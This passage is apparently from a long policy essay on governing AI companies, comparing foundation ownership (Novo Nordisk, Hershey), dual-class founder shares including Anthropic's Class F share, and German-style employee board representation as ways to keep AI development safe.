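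By September 2026 the company had raised its forecasts on strong sales of a Wegovy pill, though disappointing trial results for other drugs worried some investors, according to Calatayud in *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo*. The new board deserves little credit for that recovery, because the old board had appointed Doustdar, and he had announced his restructuring before that board left.

The foundation's decision lasted, while the one OpenAI's directors made in 2023 was reversed within days. The foundation's 77 percent of the votes helped, but it was also removing directors to support the chief executive, so he had no reason to lead his staff against it. The case shows that a foundation can replace a board, but it is much weaker evidence that a foundation could overrule a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

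The foundation also had a great deal of money at stake. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* reports that the assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion, which the holding company blamed on Novo Nordisk's share price. The foundation's grants depend partly on Novo Holdings' results, so falling sales threatened both the business and the charity, and both of the foundation's purposes gave it reason to act. Those purposes would have conflicted if the problem had been a dangerous but profitable product.

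### Hershey's attempted sale

Milton Hershey put control of his chocolate company into a trust for a school for orphans and other needy children. The trust holds shares with extra votes, so it has most of the votes but a much smaller part of the capital. In July 2016 it owned close to a third of the company, and that stake made up more than two thirds of the trust's investments, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

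In July 2002 the trustees announced they would sell the controlling stake to diversify. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company. Many people in Derry Township, where Hershey has its headquarters, were appalled. August Memmi, a township supervisor, later told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that losing the company would take away part of the community's identity.

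Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was then running for governor, asked a court to block the sale because it would harm the local community. He argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". The court granted a preliminary injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* concedes that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way, but calls the attorney general's handling of the case outrageous. It points out that Milton Hershey had considered selling the company more than once and wanted his money to serve the school's children first.

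The attorney general's office influenced who the trustees were as well as what they could sell. Some trustees who had supported the sale lost their seats after it failed. In 2016 the trust reached another agreement with the office, under which several long-serving trustees were to leave. The Lincoln Daily News wrote that more stability might make the trustees more willing to reconsider their ownership of the company. Hershey's board had just rejected a $23 billion bid from Mondelez, another food company, and Mondelez withdrew that August.

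### What the share price can and cannot measure

The failed sale gave economists an unusual chance to estimate what the trust's control cost. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used an event study, which isolates how a share price responds to a piece of news. The usual version first estimates how the share moves with the market on ordinary days. The abnormal return is whatever that relationship does not explain:

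abnormal return = R − (a + bM),

where R is the share's return on the day of the news, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier days.

Hershey's shares rose about 25 percent, from $62.50 to $78.30, when the trustees announced the sale. After the injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale and the shares fell to $65.00, about 17 percent below their peak. These percentages are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth.

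They interpret the loss as evidence of agency costs, which arise when people who manage property for others serve them poorly. At Hershey, the trust's votes kept the other shareholders from replacing a bad board or selling to a buyer who would. The trustees answered to no owner, and the schoolchildren could not dismiss them. The attorney general could take the trustees to court, but in 2002 he used that power to preserve the trust's control.

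The study is hard to dismiss even by the attorney general's own standard. If the trust held about a third of the shares, as it did in 2016, about $900 million of the lost value belonged to the charity he was supposed to protect. Sitkoff told the Lincoln Daily News in 2016 that the trust was exposing needy children's money to a risk it could avoid by diversifying, without giving up expected returns.

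But the price jump reflects more than bad management. Buyers usually pay a premium for control of any company, and part of that premium may be for savings from closing plants or cutting jobs, which would benefit shareholders at the town's expense. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale reduced social welfare as a whole, but a share price can't establish that because it leaves out the effects on people who own no shares.

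The same problem would be worse at an AI company. If its shares jumped on news that a safety-minded trust was about to lose control, that would be good evidence that investors thought the trust was costing them money. But a trust that delayed dangerous models would also cost investors money, so the jump would not show whether the trust had been usefully cautious or incompetent.

### The Danish statistics

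Denmark has many more companies controlled by foundations. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations there, about 400 of which are economically important because they own companies. Together, these industrial foundations account for a tenth of Danish private business.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with those that have other kinds of owner. They found that foundation-owned companies have much more stable ownership, replace managers less often and carry less debt. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that covers finance and investment, among other things. An earlier version of the research also reported higher survival rates.

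The effect of foundation ownership on profitability is less clear. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) predicts that such ownership will weaken directors' profit incentives, leading to less monitoring and lower performance. A foundation's long time horizon may compensate for this in companies that spend heavily on research or equipment, if they can still raise capital. The paper cites Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's 2011 study of listed foundation-owned companies as consistent with this more favourable view.

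Some of these findings are weaker evidence than they seem. If a foundation's articles forbid it to sell, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's do, its ownership will be stable whether or not anyone is thinking about the long term. Managers may change less often because the foundations are patient, or because nobody is pressing poor managers to leave. Low debt is probably one reason the companies survive, and a family firm with equally low debt might do just as well.

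It is also doubtful that the foundations caused the differences. A founder is more likely to give a foundation a profitable, established company than one about to fail. Foundations whose companies went bankrupt long ago may be missing from the data. Researchers can match companies by size, age and industry, but it is harder to match them on whatever made a founder think the business would last for generations.

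Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed this in *Corrigendum* after the original article had left it out. The researchers say they worked without interference. The funding does not justify discarding their results, but it makes replication by other teams more desirable.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

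Trustees who don't answer to an owner still respond to money and to the people around them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted when its own wealth was falling fast. Hershey's trustees yielded to pressure from a town, a court and a politician seeking votes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce OpenAI's commitments, are also elected. OpenAI's foundation must tell California in advance about certain events, including moving a headquarters out of the state, which has more to do with local jobs than with safe AI.

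The Hershey case shows that an attorney general can step in before a deal closes to stop a charity from giving up control of a company. An attorney general could try the same if OpenAI's foundation wanted to surrender its special shares, but would have to care enough to sue. Judging by Hershey, concern about jobs in the state is more likely to prompt a lawsuit than a disagreement over model testing.

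The biggest difference is the need for capital. Hershey and Novo Nordisk were established businesses long before these disputes, so neither depended on new investors to keep operating. Young AI companies have to keep raising money for computing power, and *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* warns that foundation-owned companies may grow more slowly if they cannot sell shares to the public. Novo Nordisk shows that investors will buy shares with few votes when they expect good profits, but they might be less willing if they thought the foundation would use its votes to delay the product.

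The Novo Nordisk Foundation could also see what was going wrong, because Eli Lilly's gains and Novo Nordisk's profit warnings were public and Sørensen had run the company for sixteen years. Trustees who suspect that an AI model is unsafe have no comparable figures, and will usually have to start from tests that the company designed and ran.

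## Founders who keep the deciding vote

The Novo Nordisk Foundation can outvote all other shareholders with only 28 percent of its company's capital, because most of its shares carry extra votes. Founders use such shares to keep control of companies they have mostly sold. Mark Zuckerberg holds them at Meta, and Elon Musk holds them at SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. Anthropic's founders gave themselves an unusual version of this arrangement shortly before the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

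### How a small stake becomes a majority

A dual-class company sells the public shares with one vote each, while its founders keep shares with several. Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of all the shares, each of hers carries k votes, and everyone else's carries one. Her fraction of the votes is

ke / (ke + 1 − e),

which is more than half when e > 1/(k + 1). At ten votes per share, she needs just over one eleventh of the company.

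Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he would need only 13 percent of the equity to hold the roughly 60 percent of votes that Benzinga attributes to him. Meta's directors appoint its officers and could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them. The other shareholders cannot vote him off the board even if they all agree.

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and has significant voting power through its dual-class structure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a third class of shares with no vote. It can use these to pay employees or buy other companies without diluting the voting power that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, get from their ten-vote shares.

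Dual-class share structures have become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

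### Seven founders and one share

Ten-vote shares would have been a poor way for Anthropic's founders to keep the deciding vote. The seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If every other share had one vote, ten-vote shares would give the founders about 53 percent of the votes before those gifts and 17 percent afterwards.

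Class F avoids this problem by fixing the founders' percentage of the vote instead of the number of votes per share. It consists of a single share, which belongs to Founder LLC, a company the seven founders organized. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share has 50.1 percent of the total voting power on matters submitted to stockholders generally, and no right to profits. It therefore has about 1.004 times as many votes as all other shares combined (0.501/0.499), and its vote count grows whenever Anthropic issues more voting stock. With 7.5 billion Class A shares, roughly the number after the listing, it has about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, it would have about 8.53 billion.

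The seven founders normally decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, with one vote each. Any four of them therefore control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four own less than 6 percent of the company, but together they can settle every ordinary shareholder vote, even if the public casts its entire 49.9 percent of the votes against them.

The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member and has no say in the Class F vote.

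Any four of the seven founders can also choose the directors whom the trust does not elect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that those directors are the two Amodeis and one other person. Dario Amodei can keep his seat if he, his sister and two of the other five founders vote for him. Four of those five could vote him off the board, whereas no group of shareholders can remove Zuckerberg. Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would still take a majority of the directors.

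Each founder also holds about 3.2 percent of the Class A shares, which adds 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Founders can cast these votes however they like, regardless of how the majority decides to vote the Class F shares. If all seven vote together, they have about 61 percent of the total vote.

Class F cannot remove the trust's directors. To overrule the trust, the founders need votes from the employees' Class E shares. thezvi notes that an employee's voting power in that class depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

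Public shareholders, who hold Class A, cannot remove or weaken the founders' Class F shares without the founders' consent, even if they all vote to do so. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its rights. Cooley's *description of capital stock*, the law firm's model wording for companies going public, includes a passage on these separate class votes.

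### Deadlocks and departures

Seven members cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but they can deadlock if one abstains, if their number becomes even, or if they split between several candidates and nobody gets four votes. In a deadlock, Class F generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If 70 percent of the Class A votes favour a merger, 70 percent of the Class F vote does too, and the merger gets 70 percent of the total.

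The Class A shareholders therefore decide if there is a deadlock. The founders hold about 22 percent of the Class A shares, so they would still have considerable influence unless the rules exclude those shares. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer who has taken companies public admits he would not have thought of letting the public break the tie.

Some decisions require more than a simple majority of the founders. The grounds for removing a founder from the LLC are quitting, death, selling too many shares, and "cause". Disagreeing with the other founders is not among them, so the majority should not be able to expel a dissenter for that alone.

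Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away up to 98 percent of their stake and keep a say over the Class F vote. A founder with 240 million shares would then have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83. If all seven founders gave away that much, they would own about 0.2 percent of the company and still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

As founders leave, it takes fewer people to control the share.

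| Members left in Founder LLC | Members who can direct the Class F vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a transition period begins. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement, but there is no fixed expiry date. The Straits Times reports that the founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so Class F could outlast the careers of most of the original seven.

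### The board after the founders

Once Class F is gone, the Class A shareholders will elect the directors outside Class T. Anthropic will also switch to a staggered board with three-year terms, according to The Standard. Its seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three.

Staggering directors' terms adds little protection while the trust chooses four of the seven directors, because an investor who won every other seat would still be in the minority. Staggering would matter much more if the trust's special share disappeared, which Anthropic has planned for. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares could then elect the whole board, but would need two annual meetings to win four seats.

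Companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. Most large American companies have since moved to annual elections for every director, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. At an AI company, a staggered board would delay both a buyer who wanted to abandon safety work and shareholders trying to replace directors they thought were reckless.

### What a controlled company need not do

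Nasdaq treats a listed company as controlled if one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a mostly independent board or independent committees for executive pay and board nominations, but its audit committee must still be independent.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company. Legal 500 traces the status to Class F, which Anthropic arranged to issue immediately before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the start of trading. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, attributes it to the trust's authority to elect most of the board, as does The Standard. This second explanation is more convincing because Class F has a majority only in elections for three of the seven seats. It also means Anthropic could remain a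 controlled company after the founders lose Class F.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust needs that committee's consent to fill or vacate its fourth seat, the one that gives it a majority. The ordinary rule allows only independent directors on the committee, so the exemption gives management a say in who supervises it.

### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

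The history of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, is a good argument for founders keeping their votes. Google bought it in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never made the board's membership public. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

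The scarce skills of DeepMind's researchers gave its leaders some bargaining power, but the leaders had no votes. A wholly owned company has one shareholder, which can replace the entire board. Google could have appointed independent directors to DeepMind's board and removed them later, unless it had also given someone outside Google a legal right to keep them there. DeepMind also relied on Google for money and computing power, which a board seat would not have replaced.

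Nobody can know whether an independent DeepMind would have been more careful, but its leaders asked for a check on Google after they had sold it every vote, when it no longer needed their agreement. Anthropic's founders settled their voting rights before selling any shares to the public. Doing so later is harder, even for founders who are still in charge. According to Legal 500, Cloudflare's founders are defending a lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery because they tried to add such control seven years after their company listed. In the week Anthropic filed its prospectus, another suit in the same court challenged a reorganization of Meta's shares meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control.

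### What committed founders can refuse

Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On safety, it argues that people who started a company because they worried about AI can turn down profitable but dangerous work if investors cannot replace them for doing so. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as needed to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

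Founders also know their company well because they work there every day. They can talk to the researchers who run the safety tests, whereas trustees depend on what the company tells them. When founders vote on a director, they can judge that person's decisions from their own experience of the company.

Anthropic's leaders have shown that they will sometimes give up sales. They limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that the company could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions are weaker evidence for Class F, because Anthropic made the one about Mythos Preview before the Class F share existed. Skipping image and video generators may have cost the company little if the computing power earned more elsewhere.

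It is less clear how much protection Class F adds. Under the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which had no founder share, the trust already elected most of the board. Investors could have competed for the remaining seats, but winning them would not have given them control of the company. With Class F, investors cannot win any seat without the founders' support. They also cannot outvote the founders on a merger or shareholder proposal, which protects the trust as well as the founders. But Class F also secures the Amodeis' seats against everyone except their fellow founders, which matters most if they come into conflict with the trust.

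Even founders with a secure voting majority need money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised much more in the offering, so it is in no immediate danger. But a long pause could leave it needing new money, and lenders and buyers of new stock can refuse to provide it even if they have no vote. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point.

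### The risks of founders nobody can replace

A founder who holds the deciding vote can reject shareholders' good advice as well as their bad advice. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that for years the company had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Some shareholders wanted more caution than the founder did, but they could not outvote him. Investors in an AI company might also be the first to object if its models caused expensive accidents.

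Musk and Zuckerberg can each vote without anyone else's agreement, while no single Anthropic founder controls Class F. Having seven voters reduces the risk that one person's bad judgment or temper will decide the company's future. But these seven left OpenAI together, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are siblings, so the others are likely to share Amodei's mistakes as well as his convictions. The five who are not siblings also hold senior jobs in the company he runs, and four of them would have to vote against him to remove him from the board.

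Some of Anthropic's critics doubt those convictions. The day before trading began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). They worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. The signatories included Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. If they are right, protecting the founders from investors does not solve the main problem, because the founders also want to continue development.

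The financial objection is that founders' interests diverge from other shareholders' as the founders' stakes shrink. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Amodei's stake at about 2 percent, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as chief executive. If a decision costs Anthropic's owners $10 billion, the seven founders together lose about $1 billion. After they have given away 80 percent of their shares, the same decision would cost them about $200 million. Anthropic warns investors that the founders' interests may differ from theirs, and that the Class F vote does not depend on the founders' economic stake.

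A smaller stake could improve safety, because founders who lose less from a delay have less reason to rush. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares for the same reason. But the founders also lose less from a foolish decision, and they may still want the charities that receive their shares to be rich. Founders can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds.

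The founders' stakes will probably not shrink quickly. Each founder sold 3.4 million shares in the offering, less than 2 percent of their holdings, and restrictions on further sales last up to a year.

### How the value of founder control changes with age

Investors have often done well under founder control, at least at first. Lichtenberg also reports Ritter's comparison of technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, dual-class companies returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while single-class ones returned 2.4 points less. Extra votes may have helped by letting founders pursue projects that took years to produce results. It is also possible that only founders of very promising companies could persuade investors to give them extra votes.

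*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies had higher valuations when they went public, but on average this advantage disappeared within six to nine years and later became a discount.

This pattern is plausible because a founder's knowledge is most valuable when the business is new and few others understand it. Later, the market changes and the founder may sell most of their shares, but the extra votes keep the founder in control. However, the companies in the study could have differed in ways the matching missed. Their valuations, like Hershey's share price, also leave out most effects on people who own no shares.

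Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless shareholders with no ties to the founder agree to extend them. Institutional investors have pressed for a limit of seven years. A company can also tie the expiry to the founders' departure. All supervoting shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras become ordinary ones six months after the last founder stops being an employee or director, according to its *Description of Capital Stock*. Anthropic's rule applies once fewer than three members remain, but its transition takes about three times as long.

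A seven-year limit would end Class F in November 2033. That might protect investors from founders who no longer led well, but it could come too late to help with safety. thezvi expects the share to last well beyond the time when Anthropic predicts AI will transform the world. An expiry date would also give the founders' votes to Class A shareholders, whose pressure the share was supposed to limit.

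The trustees would be a better choice than investors to decide whether to extend Class F, because they have no money in the company. They could review every few years whether the founders had kept their promises, and let Class F lapse if not. But the founders would have to agree to this rule, since it would weaken their own share.

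## Directors elected by employees

Several European countries give employees a legal right, called codetermination, to elect some members of their company's board. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, the four members elected by employees kept their seats because shareholders have no say over them. Employees can also have power without a vote, since even founders who can outvote their investors need their engineers. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but got their chief executive back by threatening to leave.

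### The German system

Large German companies have two boards. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the managers, oversees them and can dismiss them for good cause. Nobody can sit on both. Employees elect members only to the supervisory board, which is the closer equivalent of an American board of directors.

The employees' share of the seats depends on the size of the workforce.

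| Employees in Germany | Seats employees elect | Usual size of the supervisory board |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 2,000 | One third | Varies |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | Half | 12 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | Half | 16 |
| More than 20,000 | Half | 20 |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes. If it were a German company and all its employees worked in Germany, they would elect six of the twelve members of its supervisory board.

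Employees vote by secret ballot. In companies with up to 8,000 employees they normally vote directly, while in larger ones they normally elect delegates who choose the board members. Competing lists of candidates share the seats in proportion to their votes. On a board of twenty, seven of the employees' ten representatives work for the company, and one of those seven must be a senior manager. Trade unions nominate the other three, who can be outsiders. Removing a representative early takes three quarters of the votes cast by the group that elected them.

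Staff at foreign offices and subsidiaries have no vote. The European Union's Court of Justice upheld that exclusion in 2017, in a case about the travel company TUI. An AI company with researchers in several countries would have to decide whether to exclude staff abroad too.

Directors elected by employees have the same duties as other directors, including a duty to keep the company's secrets. Employees can tell their director about a failed safety test, but the director generally cannot tell them what the board said about it. Even employees who know a lot about the company may therefore know little about how their director voted.

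### A tied vote on a board of twenty

Suppose a German AI company's supervisory board has to approve the release of each new model. German law lets the board list types of decision that need its consent. The ten members elected by shareholders want to release a model, but the ten elected by employees do not.

The first vote is 10 to 10, so the proposal fails for the moment. The board can then vote on it again. If the board ties again, the chair can cast an additional vote, and the release goes ahead by 11 to 10.

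Shareholders nearly always control that extra vote. In the first round, a candidate for chair needs the votes of two thirds of the board. If no candidate gets that many, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair, and the employees' representatives choose a deputy, who has no second vote.

But the chair's extra vote counts only in a tie. If one shareholder representative abstains, the vote is 9 to 10 and the proposal fails. The employees' side can therefore stop a release by persuading one shareholder representative to abstain. The managers could still take the question to a shareholders' meeting, which can overrule the board with three quarters of the votes cast.

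Dismissing a chief executive takes longer. The first vote requires two thirds of the members, or 14 of 20. If it fails, a mediation committee has a month to make a proposal, after which 11 votes are enough. The chair gets a second vote only if that ballot fails too.

Since 1951, shareholders and employees have had equal numbers of representatives on the boards of Germany's coal and steel companies, and a neutral member whom both sides must accept can break a tie. Anthropic's seventh director, who needs the support of both the trust and a board committee, has a similar position.

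### What economists have measured

The effects of employee directors are hard to measure because companies that have them are usually larger and older than those that do not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) uses a German reform to address this problem. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, regardless of the company's size. The reform exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for existing ones. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different board rules for decades.

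Older companies might differ from newer ones for other reasons, so the economists also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change on that date. The estimated effect is

(older − newer stock corporations) − (older − newer limited liability companies).

For example, if older stock corporations had 12 percent more capital than newer ones, and older limited liability companies had 5 percent more than newer ones, the estimate would be 7 percentage points.

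Jäger and his colleagues found that companies with employee directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. Many economists had expected employee directors to reduce investment, because owners would fear that workers would claim part of the returns. These companies also outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. The study found no increase in wages relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and no clear effect on profits or the cost of borrowing.

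A later review of research from several countries, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, finds that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. One explanation it offers is that codetermination laws give workers little authority, which fits the rule for tied votes. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that workers earned more at companies with employee directors, but mainly because those companies were larger and more unionized.

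Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid reached a less favourable conclusion in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004). They found that German companies whose employees had half the board seats traded at a 31 percent discount to those whose employees had a third. Employees get half the seats only in companies with more than 2,000 employees, so some of the discount may reflect other differences between large and medium-sized companies. Even so, results from companies where employees have a third of the seats may not hold where they have half.

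These studies weaken the objection that employee directors would ruin an AI company, but none of them measured product safety, so they don't show whether such directors would make the company more careful. The rise in investment might even worry safety advocates, since an AI company's main investment is computing power.

Employees' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The representatives' presence did not prevent the fraud, though one case cannot show whether they made it more or less likely.

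### What employees can see

The case for letting employees elect directors is stronger at an AI company than at most others. The people who train and test a model are the first to learn if it behaves dangerously, and many of them can judge how serious the problem is. Shareholders and trustees usually learn about it later, from managers. Employees can also compare what candidates say about safety with what happens at work.

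In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. They complained, according to Time, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, called employees "an important line of safety defense". An anonymous channel depends on directors who want to listen. A director elected by employees would have more reason to listen, and could raise the concern at a board meeting and vote on it.

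But employees can also see a warning and misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. Many employees never see such evidence, because they work in sales or finance or because the company restricts access to its research.

### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed that attack, employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones.

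The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, and the software developer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August. The most senior signatories include Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's other founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

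The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, so someone could sign and still think the present pace is fine. CNN's Hadas Gold described them as urging the government to slow development, which is more than they requested.

The statement is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissenters, but weaker evidence of how employees would vote. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only a quarter of its staff, and nobody asked the employees who did not sign what they thought.

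Signing also did not require anyone to oppose their employer. Amodei signed, and OpenAI agreed in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the world would need to pace AI at some point if development accelerated enough. Sam Altman had called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. An employee-elected director would face the harder question of whether their own company should delay a model while its rivals carried on. The signatories asked for government action partly because a company that delays alone puts itself at such a disadvantage.

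### Employees' shares and jobs

Employees of AI companies have a lot of money at stake. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Someone who sold exactly 20 percent for $2 million would have kept shares worth $8 million. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion. By the time it listed, its valuation had risen more than twentyfold, though part of that increase was new investors' money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to create a "tsunami" of employee wealth.

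An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a delayed release takes 10 percent off the price. She may not vote for the release, but she has a financial interest in it. A company could require employee-elected directors to exchange their shares for a fixed sum before they join the board. German unions similarly expect the representatives they support to give most of their board fees to a foundation. Such rules change the directors' incentives but not those of the employees who elect them. Paying all staff in cash would go further, but few companies would risk losing their best researchers to a rival that offered shares.

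Staff may also side with management out of loyalty or fear, as some OpenAI employees probably did when they signed the 2023 letter. A secret ballot would remove much of the fear, especially if an outside body counted the votes and every candidate could write to all the staff. But it would not change loyalty, so if employees sincerely trust a reckless chief executive, a fair election will give that executive another ally on the board.

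Employee-elected directors also need protection after the vote. German law forbids a company to penalize them for their work on the board, but those in seats reserved for employees lose their seats if they leave the company. An AI company could let such directors finish their terms even if it dismissed them from their jobs. It could also let employees elect outsiders, such as a former colleague or an independent safety researcher, as German employees can for union seats.

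Management also has an advantage because it decides who works at the company. If 300 of 5,300 employees worked on safety, they would have less than 6 percent of the votes, and hiring more salespeople would shrink that share. If only safety staff could elect one of the directors, the rest of the company could not outvote them for that seat. Germany sets a precedent by reserving a seat for a senior manager. But managers could still move people off safety teams or close the teams, as OpenAI did with two of its safety teams. Someone other than management, perhaps a committee of independent directors, would have to maintain the list of voters, and people who were reassigned could keep their votes for a year or two.

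Even a perfectly run staff election gives people outside the company no representation. Employees suffer some of the harm a model causes, but unlike most people at risk, they also earn a living from it. Their interests can therefore conflict with the public's, for example over whether to cancel a profitable model. This seems a good reason not to give employees a majority of the board, though not a reason to deny them a seat or two.

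### What Anthropic's Class E shares allow

Anthropic's Class E shares give employees other than the founders a vote on what NDTV Profit calls "limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) relayed a report that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

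The most important known use of these votes is to decide whether the founders can override the trust. This gives employees real power, but only to respond to someone else's proposal. They cannot use their votes to elect or remove a director because, as Popular AI points out, the trust and the founders' company together elect every director.

The votes are also very unequal, because they depend mostly on how many shares each person has pledged to charity. Someone who pledged 100,000 shares would have about a hundred times the votes of someone who pledged 1,000, and a safety researcher who joined last month might have hardly any. This makes some sense, because the most powerful voters have promised to give away part of what they would gain from a higher share price. But early employees received the most shares, so they could pledge the most, and they are likely to have known the founders longest.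 The staff will lose these votes when Class F expires, just as the trust becomes more powerful.

Anthropic could let a class of employee shares elect a director, as the trust's share does. The trust's three directors need a fourth vote to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and they could get it from the employees' director if that director replaced one of the three whom the founders' votes now choose. But the founders would have to agree to this, and the new director might well support Amodei.

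### Proposals in the United States

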